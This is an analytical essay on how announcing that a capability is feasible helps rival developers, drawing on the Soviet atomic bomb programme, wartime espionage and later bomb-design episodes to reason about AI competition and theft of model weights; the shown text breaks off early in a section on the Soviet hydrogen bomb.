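# What AI developers reveal by showing that a capability is possible

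## What a feasibility signal tells a rival, and how to measure it

When an AI company announces a model that can do something new, or a state tests a new weapon, rivals learn that the thing can be done, even if they obtain no documents or machines. A feasibility signal is any observable fact from which an outsider can infer that someone has achieved a capability or could achieve it, such as a press release, a benchmark score, a test explosion, or a research group that suddenly stops publishing. The best-known estimate of such a signal's value comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). With the atomic bomb in mind, Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows that his problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

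Wiener reached the claim by analogy with codebreaking. A codebreaker most needs to know that the text in front of him means something, and senders who want to waste his time mix nonsense in with the real messages. Wiener thought of natural science as the same kind of work. A physicist may fear spending years on a question that has no answer, and a public demonstration removes that fear. He concluded that the only secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that it could be built, and that once others knew this, they would need "merely a few years" to build their own.

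Wiener's fifty per cent is a figure of speech. He did not explain whether he meant half the time, half the money or half the ideas, and he cited no case where it had been measured. His estimate of a few years depends on many countries already having able scientists and laboratories, so a government with neither gains very little from the news that a bomb works.

### Existence, direction and method

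A press release, a lecture that names the technique and a stolen hard drive all give a rival information, but what the rival can do with it varies enormously. This information can be of three kinds. Existence is the knowledge that a thing can be done. Direction is knowledge of the general route to it. Method is knowledge of the details needed to do it, such as an AI system's code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The confirmation effect is any change in a rival's decisions or speed that results from existence alone.

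These grades only partly match an older and better-known classification. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), catalogues ways that true information can cause harm. Its "data hazard" comes from specifics, such as a blueprint or a pathogen's genetic sequence, and corresponds to method. Its "idea hazard" comes from a general idea without the details, and it covers two grades. One of Bostrom's examples is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which is direction. In the same paragraph he adds that merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible can raise the chance that somebody replicates it, which is existence.

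Bostrom's "attention hazard" needs separate treatment because it involves no new knowledge. An adversary must search among countless ways to do harm, and publicity for one of them shortens the search, even if it has been in the open literature for years. An attention hazard and a confirmation effect look much alike from outside, since both end with more people working on the problem, but they call for different remedies. A developer can reduce an attention hazard by giving less publicity to an idea that is already widely known. However, a demonstration that settles a real doubt stays informative even with little publicity. Bostrom also warns that clumsy concealment can backfire, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

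Thilo Hagendorff's *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) offers a finer scale for AI research. It has eight steps from an idea to a ready-made product, including a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper and source code. Most of the steps differ in how much of the method is shared. Hagendorff notes that the fewer details researchers share, the more expertise an outsider needs to reproduce their work. Showing only that a capability exists belongs at the bottom of such a scale, since the copier still has to do all of the work.

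### A worked example: whether to start

The figures in this example are invented. A rival values a capability at 10 billion dollars, and a programme to build it would cost 3 billion whether or not it succeeds. The rival starts only if the probability of success times the value exceeds the cost, which requires a probability above 0.3. Before any news, it puts the probability (its "prior") at 0.2, so the expected value is 2 billion dollars and it does not start. Then a competitor demonstrates the capability, and the rival raises its estimate to 0.9, leaving a 0.1 chance that the report is false or that it fails to repeat the result. The expected value is now 9 billion dollars, so it starts.

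Information theory measures in bits how much the rival learned. One bit is what a person learns from the toss of a fair coin. News that something is true carries log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the rival gave it beforehand. The table applies this formula to four rivals, and its last column treats the news as certain.

| Prior | Expected value before the news | Starts before the news? | Starts after it? | Information in the news |
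|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.1 billion | no | yes | 6.6 bits |
| 0.2 | $2 billion | no | yes | 2.3 bits |
| 0.4 | $4 billion | yes | yes | 1.3 bits |
| 0.9 | $9 billion | yes | yes | 0.15 bits |

Bits measure how much a signal surprises a rival, which is a poor guide to how it affects what the rival does. The rival at 0.4 learns more than one bit and does what it was going to do anyway. The rival at 0.01 is far more surprised than the one at 0.2, but both make the same decision. Rivals at 0.29 and 0.31 receive almost the same information, yet only the first changes course. (A rival that has already started may still respond by hiring faster or spending more, which this start-or-stop rule leaves out.) The value of a feasibility signal therefore can't be determined from the signal alone, because it depends on the rival's estimate before the signal.

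The effect of a feasibility signal also depends on whose beliefs it changes inside the rival organisation. Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, list "convincibility" among the factors that lead from a new capability to its misuse. Their example is a scammer who already understands that voice cloning would work but has to persuade a superior to pay for it. A weapons laboratory or an AI company has the same problem on a larger scale. Its researchers may have put the probability that a capability is feasible at 0.9 for years while the finance ministry or the board put it at 0.2. A demonstration abroad gives the researchers an argument they could not have produced themselves. The table should therefore use the prior of whoever controls the 3 billion.

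The example favours Wiener by holding the prize at 10 billion dollars after the demonstration, although the rival can now at best come second. At a probability of 0.9, the programme is worth its cost only if second place is worth more than about 3.3 billion. Where the winner takes nearly everything, a demonstration can therefore discourage a rival from building the thing even while confirming that it is possible. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a game-theoretic study of competing developers, reports that developers who learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut corners on safety to win.

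### A second worked example: how long the search takes

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival has started. It has eight equally promising routes, one of which works, and it tests them one at a time, taking three months for each. On average it will test four and a half routes, so the expected search lasts 13.5 months. If somebody tells the rival which route works, it needs three months. A hint that narrows the choice to four routes reduces the expected search to 7.5 months.

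Knowing only that the capability exists leaves the rival's 13.5 months unchanged, because it gives the rival no reason to prefer one route to another. But it does keep the rival from giving up. Suppose a rival begins with even odds that none of the eight routes works. After six failures, it sees only a 0.2 probability that any route works, or 0.1 for each of the two left, and many research directors would stop there. After the same six failures, a rival that knows the capability exists and trusts its list of routes gives each of the remaining two a probability of 0.5, so it has good reason to continue.

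How much a rival gains from learning which route works also depends on its resources. A rival that can afford to test all eight routes at once finishes in three months whether or not anyone names the right one, so the information saves it seven-eighths of the cost but no time.

Economists have formalised the part about giving up. In the model of Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, two firms pay to work on a project whose opening stage may be impossible. Let α be the initial probability that the stage can be solved, and H the rate at which a firm solves it if so. As long as each firm would announce a success at once, silence up to time t lowers both firms' belief to

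αe^(−2Ht) / (αe^(−2Ht) + 1 − α).

The 2 appears because each firm counts its competitor's silence as well as its own failure. If the belief starts at 0.5 and the success rate is one every two years per firm, two years of silence lower the belief to 0.12. An announced success raises it to 1. Since research costs money, a firm that hears nothing for long enough quits, which gives the other firm a reason to keep a success secret. In equilibrium, a firm that succeeds early announces it and takes the credit, but one that succeeds later keeps quiet, hoping its competitor will soon quit.

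An announcement in this model reveals the solution itself, so the competitor gains more than it would from learning only that a solution exists. An earlier model by Choi comes closer to isolating the effect of that knowledge alone. As Song and Zhao describe it, firms in Choi's model automatically see each other's successes, and one firm's success always helps the other by signalling that the problem is easier than it might have been. Real firms see less than that. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), which also models feasibility as unknown, starts from the observation that a company may miss both its competitor's breakthrough and its competitor's silent exit. Failures in particular tend to stay private, so a firm can keep testing an approach that a rival has already found doesn't work.

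Some experimental evidence also suggests that people search more after seeing others succeed. Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025), in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, had 154 people hunt for treasure on a board of hexagons, 120 of them in groups of four and the rest alone. Each dig used up between 5 and 35 points. Treasures lay in clusters of three, so a find showed players where to dig next by raising the odds in neighbouring cells from about 0.05 to at least 0.33. Players saw each other's finds but not each other's failures. In one version, only the finder could dig near a find, so the other players could not use its location. They still searched significantly more often immediately after another player found something.

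That is a modest confirmation effect of a sort. Over the game as a whole, players who could watch others did not dig for new clusters significantly more than those who played alone. Anyone who had played a few rounds also knew that the board held treasure, so the result concerns encouragement and has little to do with belief in feasibility. When anyone could dig around a find, knowing where to dig attracted players, who searched in 90 per cent of the turns that followed a find. But they also got in each other's way and wasted some digs. The groups needed 8.4 digs per treasure, compared with about 7 when finders had exclusive rights.

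### The "Goldilocks zone"

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers attackers who might misuse AI papers, but its framework applies to rivals with little change. Two things limit what a reader gains from a paper. The first is "counterfactual possession", the chance that the reader would have got the knowledge anyway, through independent discovery, from other attackers or from a later publication. The second is the reader's capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge, which may take money, equipment and skills that a paper can't supply.

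Together, these limits leave a middle band of actors who gain from the knowledge because they can use it but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this band the "Goldilocks zone". Its boundaries depend on the kind of knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the insight (the "Einstein case"), the zone extends up to very capable actors. If the knowledge is working attack software (the "script kiddie" case, after hackers who run other people's programs), the zone extends down to people with hardly any skill. Within a single AI publication, the scientific insight helps strong groups most, the code helps weaker ones, and the trained weights help those who cannot afford the training.

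When a rival learns only that a capability exists, the zone consists of organisations that could do the work but had not yet persuaded themselves to fund it. The lower boundary is high because a rival that receives no direction or method must supply both. The upper boundary depends more on conviction than on skill, since a rival leaves the zone as soon as it believes the capability is possible, whether or not it has built anything. The zone may contain many organisations for a startling new kind of weapon and almost none for the next model in a series that everyone is watching.

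### Two positions

One view, which goes back to Wiener, is that knowing something is feasible is most of the secret. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes a version of this claim in arguing against trying to regulate ideas. It says that researchers have replicated AI breakthroughs with little information about how they work, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek followed OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with its own R1 within a few months. But such examples support Wiener only to the extent that the followers worked from the fact of success alone, and few announcements convey only that. A price, a response time or a chart of test scores can also give rivals some idea of where to look.

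The opposing view is that well-resourced rivals already believe the capability is possible. Leading companies and governments read the same papers, employ people with the same training and can extend the same trend lines, so on this view their prior is already 0.9 and an announcement changes nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe partly agree, because a state may well employ researchers who could do the work unaided. But they object to generalizing from the most capable actors, because many others have less talent and computing power.

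In effect, the two camps disagree about two quantities in the worked examples, the prior and the number of plausible routes. If everybody can see a single obvious route and doubts only whether it works, rivals who learn that the capability exists also learn which route to take, and Wiener's half may be too low. If success depended on a clever trick, the announcement prompts many people to look for the trick but doesn't reveal what it is. In either case, a rival that was already funding the search and had no intention of stopping gains almost nothing. Both camps could easily be right about different rivals.

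### Why the dates do not settle it

Time saved is how much sooner a rival reaches a capability than it would have without the information. Researchers can observe when the rival succeeded, but they have to estimate when it would have succeeded otherwise. Suppose a developer announces a capability in January and a rival matches it in September. The announcement may have convinced the rival to start. The rival may instead have been at work for two years and finished on schedule, in which case the announcement saved it no time. It may have stolen the method, as Soviet spies did from the wartime American bomb project. Or it may have copied the public product, for instance by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The eight-month gap would be the same in each case, but the time saved could be zero or several years.

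A few pages before his claim about the fifty per cent, Wiener describes an integral equation that came up during the Second World War in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. He had helped to solve equations of that type, but secrecy kept the projects apart, and it took the equivalent of three independent discoveries for all of them to have the results. If the projects had belonged to three rival countries and the fastest had announced its result, observers would have taken the other two for imitators. Wiener estimated that secrecy caused a delay of six months to a year, and probably much more. This is one of the few estimates of time lost through missing information, but it comes from a participant and concerns knowledge of a method, not just knowledge that one exists.

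Public dates can mislead about the order of events. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a formal model of competition between AI firms in which a capability becomes observable only some time after a firm has it internally. In the model, a longer lag lets the firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. The same lag can make independent work look like imitation. A rival that releases its model in September may have had it running the previous December, before the announcement that supposedly inspired it.

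The time a demonstration saves rivals also depends on when another developer would have made it. If a second company would have demonstrated the same capability three months later, the first demonstration saved rivals at most about three months. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore this consideration when deciding whether to publish, and to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That seems right as a rule of conduct, but anyone measuring the time saved has to take other developers into account.

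Records of what the rival believed and funded before the signal arrived are better evidence than the dates. If its programme already had staff and a budget, the confirmation effect can at most have made it larger or faster. If officials approved the money a month after the signal and the minutes cite the foreign success, that suggests the signal prompted the funding. Arbitrary design choices that match the original suggest theft or copying, because an independent team would seldom make the same ones. A lack of dead ends also suggests guidance, since a team choosing blindly among eight routes would pick the right one first only one time in eight. Companies and governments rarely open such records while the race is on, so estimates of the time saved, including the one for OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, depend heavily on judgement about what rivals would otherwise have done.

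## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1941 to 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Since the early 1990s, Russian archives have released many of the project's decrees, staffing requests and intelligence reports, so historians can compare what the Soviet government knew in a given month with what it was doing about it. The best-known account is *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) by David Holloway, a historian at Stanford University.

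Soviet physicists needed little persuading that a bomb might be possible. *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) explains that by 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated how much material an explosive chain reaction would need, starting from a paper that the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain. Officials were harder to convince. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a history that draws on Russian publications, reports that most people expected to wait at least 15 to 20 years for any practical use of atomic energy. In 1940 three senior members of the Academy of Sciences warned the government that Britain, the United States and Germany were spending heavily on the problem. The chemist Nikolai Semenov asked a ministry to speed up work on a bomb, but it practically ignored him. Nuclear research stopped when Germany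 invaded in June 1941. News from abroad should matter most in a situation like this, where researchers believe in a bomb but the people who control the money do not.

### Reports from Britain

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, six physicists advising the British government, concluded that Britain could build a bomb within two or three years, and proposed a way to produce the material for it. Their report reached Moscow in October. Holloway identifies the source as John Cairncross, one of five Cambridge graduates who spied for the Soviet Union. Shamberg describes a similar message from London a few weeks earlier and credits it to another of the five, Donald Maclean. The information was mainly about which approach to pursue. Its evidence that a bomb was possible was only expert opinion, since nobody had yet built one.

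The Soviet government did nothing with the intelligence. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and a weapon three years away could not stop them. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap because the Cambridge spies' material seemed too good. According to Shamberg, Stalin dismissed the first reports as disinformation meant to draw scarce resources away from the war. A government that steals information has to consider whether the enemy planted it, a doubt that hardly arises with a public explosion.

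The early reports mostly led to more spying. On 10 March 1942 Beria sent Stalin a summary of the British work and recommended coordinating Soviet research. A review of Holloway's book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, argues that Beria deserves the credit for starting the atomic espionage and first alerting Stalin. On 14 June Moscow radioed its agents in Berlin, London and New York that the White House had reportedly set aside a large sum for a secret bomb project. *A Bit More on Nuclear Espionage* (2020) quotes this message from Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun*. The historian John Earl Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Moscow also sent its American station a list of scientists to approach, but the station never managed to contact any of them. Putting espionage first was reasonable, since Stalin and Beria had little trust in the information they had,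 and a few more agents cost far less than an atomic industry.

### Flerov's inference from silence

The physicist Georgii Flerov, who had co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium in 1940, inferred from foreign journals, without any help from spies, that the United States, Britain and Germany were secretly working on a bomb. He noticed that physicists in all three countries had stopped publishing on uranium fission, and he could find no new results after the autumn of 1941. He was right about the Americans. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that Glenn Seaborg's group in California submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review*, and that the details were not published until after the war. Flerov lobbied colleagues and officials, then wrote to Stalin in the spring or summer of 1942 (accounts differ). An intelligence officer, Leonid Kvasnikov, noticed the same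 gap in the journals and asked Soviet stations abroad to find out where the research was being done.

The missing papers were a limited signal that a bomb was feasible. They showed only that other governments thought the subject worth hiding, and a government can hide a project that later fails. They also gave no direction or method for building a bomb. Flerov read the German silence in the same way as the American one, but he was at best half right about Germany, which had physicists working on uranium but essentially decided against building a bomb. An AI company that stops publishing gives its rivals the same sort of clue, which could mislead them in the same way.

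Historians doubt that Flerov's letter changed much. Shamberg does not consider it decisive, and Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books (1995), was unsure whether it would have mattered on its own. By then Stalin also had the British material and a report about German work. On 28 September 1942 he signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, and in February 1943 the State Defence Committee, which ran the war, put a small project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. By the end of April 1944 his laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. The mining target was four tons of uranium salts a year.

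According to Holloway, Kurchatov concluded from the stolen MAUD report that the bomb was "much more feasible than we had thought". Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's research, quotes Kurchatov telling a senior official that espionage had allowed Soviet scientists to bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem.

### Fuchs and Hall

From 1944 the Soviet Union also had spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the American-led Manhattan Project designed its atomic bombs. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain and joined the British team. Ted Hall was a 19-year-old American who offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York. Neither knew that the other was spying.

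Spies in the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union information about how to build the bomb. Fuchs gave a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and he had already passed on facts about plutonium that Soviet scientists could not have measured because they had no samples. Guive Assadi's *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021) puts the total from all the Manhattan Project spies at about 10,000 pages. More than that probably leaked, since the role of one spy, Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years, according to the Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

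By the spring of 1945, Moscow held some of the most closely guarded technical information in the world but had barely increased its spending. In May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project then employed about 1,000 people or fewer, roughly as many as the German one. Beria was still suspicious after four years of reports. According to Carnegie Quarterly, a KGB officer told a colleague that Beria had thought from the start that the enemy was luring the Soviet Union into huge spending on work "which had no future".

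A second spy describing the same bomb helped Beria judge whether to trust the intelligence. A single agent might be under FBI control or might have made mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that Beria gave each source a one-in-five chance of being under enemy control. If the sources were independent, the chance that both were controlled would be one in 25, and two separately invented designs would be unlikely to agree. Beria knew no physics, but he could check whether two documents matched. This reasoning fails if the same deception operation controls both spies, because whoever runs it would make their stories agree. Khariton and other Soviet scientists therefore checked everything in Fuchs's description for themselves, and as Assadi notes, the project's leaders had reason to believe they would be executed if the first test failed.

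Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and they pursued them, crediting him with remarkable intuition. Much of the stolen information about how to build the bomb therefore reached the laboratory as suggestions about what to research, and Soviet scientists repeated some work whose results the Soviet Union already had.

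### Hiroshima

Soviet physicists learned little from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 that Fuchs hadn't already told them. Yet two weeks later Stalin signed a decree that created a Special Committee under Beria, with the power to give orders to any ministry, and a directorate to run the new plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. According to official figures, the project involved more than 600,000 people in 1951. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and more than 100,000 were prospecting for it or mining it in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the production plants.

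Proof that an atomic bomb would work was only one reason the Soviet Union put more money into its project after August 1945. Stalin already had good evidence that a bomb would work. Agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device in July 1945, and at the Potsdam conference that month President Truman told him of a weapon of unusual destructive force. The proof in August made success seem more likely, but the cost and value of a bomb changed at the same time. The cost fell because the war was ending and people and factories were becoming available, and the value rose enormously because Stalin now expected the United States to use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement.

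The evidence suggests that value was the largest of the three. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Soviet leaders were well informed about the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima but had not understood what the bomb would mean for international relations. Holloway adds that the explosion was more destructive than they had anticipated, and agents had forecast a yield of only 5 kilotons for the July test. Learning that a bomb could work was probably the smaller part of what changed for Stalin. It may have mattered more to Beria, who had objected all along that the reports might be false.

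Beria continued to check Soviet work against what the Americans had demonstrated. The physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, one of two Soviet observers at the American tests in the Pacific in 1946, also watched the first Soviet test in 1949. Shortly after the explosion, Beria asked him whether it looked like what he had seen in the Pacific.

### The Smyth Report and its critics

On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history and explanation of the Manhattan Project. The report gave Soviet readers a great deal of direction. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), which Assadi quotes, that they could learn from it how big the effort had been and which paths might work, and could guess from its omissions which paths probably would not. Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems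 in separating isotopes and as a primer for thousands of engineers and workers new to the field. Because the report was public, they could share it widely, whereas Kurchatov had to keep the stolen papers in his desk drawer.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and was famously strict about security, allowed the report to be published. He and his colleagues believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about so important a matter, and that the Soviets would probably learn most of the contents anyway. They also thought a single approved text would show tens of thousands of former employees what they could and could not discuss, which might slow leaks to journalists.

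The decision rested on a disputed view of what helps a rival. Groves thought the most technical and advanced details were the ones worth guarding, while his critics thought that knowing the general outline of the American programme would save the Soviets more time. Gordin concludes that in the late 1940s Groves's critics were "more right than wrong".

That seems correct, with two qualifications. First, the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every method of producing the bomb's material at once, and a rival rich enough to do that gains less from learning which method works. The report helped it more by listing the problems with each method. Second, neither Groves nor his critics knew how much the spies had taken. The report had deliberate gaps, and the Soviets filled some of them with stolen information, so the outline was more useful to them than it would have been to a country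 without spies.

### How much time the spying saved

Assadi quotes Holloway's judgement that, without intelligence about the American bomb, the Soviet Union could have built its own by 1951 or 1952, which implies that the intelligence saved two to three years. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) gives a range of six months to two years, and historians commonly settle on one to two. These figures are judgements based on how far Soviet physicists had got by 1941 and which steps the stolen material spared them, not on a detailed model of the programme. Assadi describes Holloway's figure as apparently a subjective guess, but says it deserves some deference because Holloway made the most thorough study of the programme in English.

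American forecasts from the late 1940s offer a rough check on Holloway's dates, because the forecasters did not allow for Soviet spying. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many of them. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that another country would need about five years. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet test and mid-1953 as the probable one. By July 1949 it had ruled out a bomb before mid-1951, according to Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues in *Book Review Roundtable*. These dates are close to Holloway's, but the agreement is weak evidence, because Gordin shows that people kept saying "five years" whatever year it was and often meant different things by having a bomb.

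In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin doubts that the spying saved any time. The Soviets repeatedly checked and adapted what they received, and he thinks this work may have taken as much time as the spying saved, though he concedes that they "surely saved much uncertainty". Assadi reasonably replies that checking an existing design should normally be easier than deriving a new one. He also argues that the spying could have affected whether and when the Korean War began, even if it only removed the risk of a long delay to the Soviet bomb. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that his own bomb would deter the Americans.

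The uranium shortage is a better reason to distrust the higher estimates. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from, while Groves had secretly secured 97 per cent of the world's known supply. The Soviets did not discover large deposits in their zone of Germany until 1946. Gordin thinks the shortage, ruined heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed the Soviet programme most. Soviet searchers found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town in 1945, and Khariton remembered Kurchatov saying that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That is about as much time as many historians think all Soviet espionage saved.

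The dates of the programme support this. Kurchatov had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945 and at first promised a Soviet one for 1947. The experimental reactor started in December 1946, the first production reactor started in June 1948, and the test followed in August 1949. A bomb needs both a design and material, so it can't be ready until both are. If the plutonium could not have arrived before 1949, having the design in 1945 instead of 1948 would have saved no time.

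Even so, spying probably saved time by shortening the slower track. The Soviets received information about plutonium, reactors and isotope separation plants. Assadi explains that their poor ore was good enough for making plutonium but would have made a uranium bomb slower and more expensive, so the stolen plutonium design helped them get around Western control of good ore. Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. This gives some independent support to Holloway's date, because a programme that relied on enriched uranium would have had to wait at least until then. An estimate that spying saved one to two years looks defensible, with much of the saving coming from the choice of plutonium over uranium.

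These estimates all cover the time saved by espionage, and no historian has separately estimated the time saved by Hiroshima. As late as May 1945, the Soviet plan for the following year was still essentially laboratory work. If no bomb had exploded that summer, the project might have stayed at that level for years. The bombing may therefore have saved more time than the spies did, although much of that saving would have come from Stalin's fear of an American monopoly.

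### Farm Hall and the Nth Country Experiment

Two other groups of physicists worked on the problem without spies, and the first had little more than news reports to go on. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge fitted with hidden microphones. When the BBC announced the bombing of Hiroshima at 6 p.m. on 6 August, Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project, refused to believe it and suggested that some dilettante had fooled the Allies. After the nine o'clock news he and his colleagues accepted it and began to argue about how much material such a bomb would need. Heisenberg was confused about the amount that night, but on 14 August he gave the others a lecture that was much closer to the truth.

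This comes close to the situation Wiener had in mind with his fifty per cent, although the Germans had already worked on fission for years and had newspaper reports to help them by the time of the lecture. What the episode proves also depends on what Heisenberg already knew. Holloway lists several explanations. The writer Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg had understood the problem all along and concealed it, in which case Hiroshima taught him little. Peierls, who had once been his assistant, said that Heisenberg was very bad at arithmetic. A third possibility is that Heisenberg had never been keen enough on a bomb to work out properly what it would require. If so, the eight days at Farm Hall are one of the clearest historical examples of a confirmation effect, since the news led an able physicist to do a calculation that he could have done years before. But the calculation took far less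 work than building the reactors or separation plants that Germany would still have needed.

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory recruited a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from open sources, which by then included twenty years of public literature. When they needed an experimental result, they described the experiment in writing, and Livermore's specialists supplied an answer. By 1967 the physicists had a design that the laboratory judged credible.

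A handful of newcomers, given direction and certain that a solution existed, recreated much of the method on paper in under three years. The experiment cannot show how much the certainty helped, because Livermore had no comparison group that doubted whether a bomb was possible. It also produced only a paper design, with no fissile material, factory or test. Even so, it counts against Groves's view of what needed guarding. Able people could work out a design for themselves, and the Soviet Union still had to build an industry after it had a design in 1945.

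### Why copying took four years

The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years. The Soviet Union, which had the American design, took four years from the start of its crash programme. Britain took almost six years, from its decision in January 1947 to its test in October 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Gordin points out that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did.

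The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi offered an explanation in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Drawing on interviews with weapon designers and the history of several national programmes, they argued that making a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that documents convey poorly. A designer learns which approximations to trust, and a machinist learns how to handle an unfamiliar metal, mostly by working beside somebody who already knows. A country that obtains only the documents must develop this skill itself, so copying a bomb partly means reinventing it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the existing designers retired without training successors, the world would to some extent have "uninvented" nuclear weapons.

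The dates alone don't prove their case, because the Soviet Union and Britain were also much poorer than the United States, and the Soviets were very short of uranium. Both countries might have been slow even if blueprints contained everything a builder needs to know. The designers' descriptions of how they learned their work are stronger evidence. The Livermore result also fits the argument, because tacit skill should matter most in the stages those physicists never reached.

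### Assadi's lesson for AI

Drawing on this history, Assadi argues that how much rivals could gain by spying on AI developers depends on where progress comes from. According to the scaling hypothesis, existing techniques will eventually produce AI that transforms society if developers make neural networks large enough. If that is true, he argues, rivals lack hardware and the will to pay for it, and stolen ideas about algorithms would help them little. If progress depends instead on a few abstract insights, one spy could give a rival something as useful as the American bomb design. However, Assadi notes that even believers in scale admit that large training runs take a great deal of tweaking, and spies could pass on that engineering knowledge or ideas about data and computing power. He thinks they would find it much harder to transfer "research taste", the tacit sense of which problems are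 worth working on.

The Soviet case gives the claim some support. Building the bomb was an enormous project, and even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union spent years finding uranium and building reactors. But many of the 10,000 stolen pages were about the equipment needed to work at that scale, and those pages probably saved the most time. A spy inside a large AI project might help a rival just as much by learning how the developer keeps a huge training run from failing.

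The claim also applies only to what spies can pass on. If a rival lacks the will to invest, a public demonstration may supply it, as Hiroshima did for Stalin. Where progress comes mainly from scale, stolen ideas may matter less, but an announcement that the spending worked could matter more, especially to a government or board that has the money but doubts that spending it would work.

Model weights are a bigger problem for the claim. A spy in the 1940s could not steal an industry's output. The physicist Alan Nunn May passed the Soviets 162 micrograms of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb, and they still had to build their own plants. By contrast, weights are the product of a training run, and a thief can copy them as a file. The more of a model's ability comes from expensive computation, the more money the thief saves. Assadi's conclusion holds better for ideas than for finished models,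 though a rival with stolen weights would still need chips to run them and would not have learned how to train the next model.

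## The hydrogen bomb in the Soviet Union and Britain

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and it can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence obtained the early American plans for one, as it had for the atomic bomb, but this time the plans did not work. Soviet scientists therefore had an unworkable design to guide them for years before anyone proved that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

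The plans followed a concept, later called the Classical Super, that the physicist Edward Teller had championed since 1942. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to continue. Within months, new calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that Teller's concept had almost no chance of working. Ulam and Teller found a very different approach in early 1951, and the United States tested it on 1 November 1952. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) drew on a secret history that Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theory at Los Alamos, wrote a few months before the test. Bethe thought that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure".

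Holloway recounts in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Teller disagreed, replying that scientists could have reached the successful design by modifying the early ideas. Teller also feared that Fuchs had passed on one idea that later became central to that design. Russian archives have since shown that Fuchs did pass it on, but that it helped the Soviets little, as Bethe had argued.

### Signals before anyone had a workable design

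The most detailed account of what the Soviets knew is *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* by German Goncharov, a physicist who joined the Soviet project in 1952 and later used the Russian Presidential Archive, which was closed to foreign scholars. Goncharov dates the first intelligence reports to 1945. On 19 October that year, The Times of London covered a speech by the physicist Marcus Oliphant, who said it was now possible to make a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those used against Japan.

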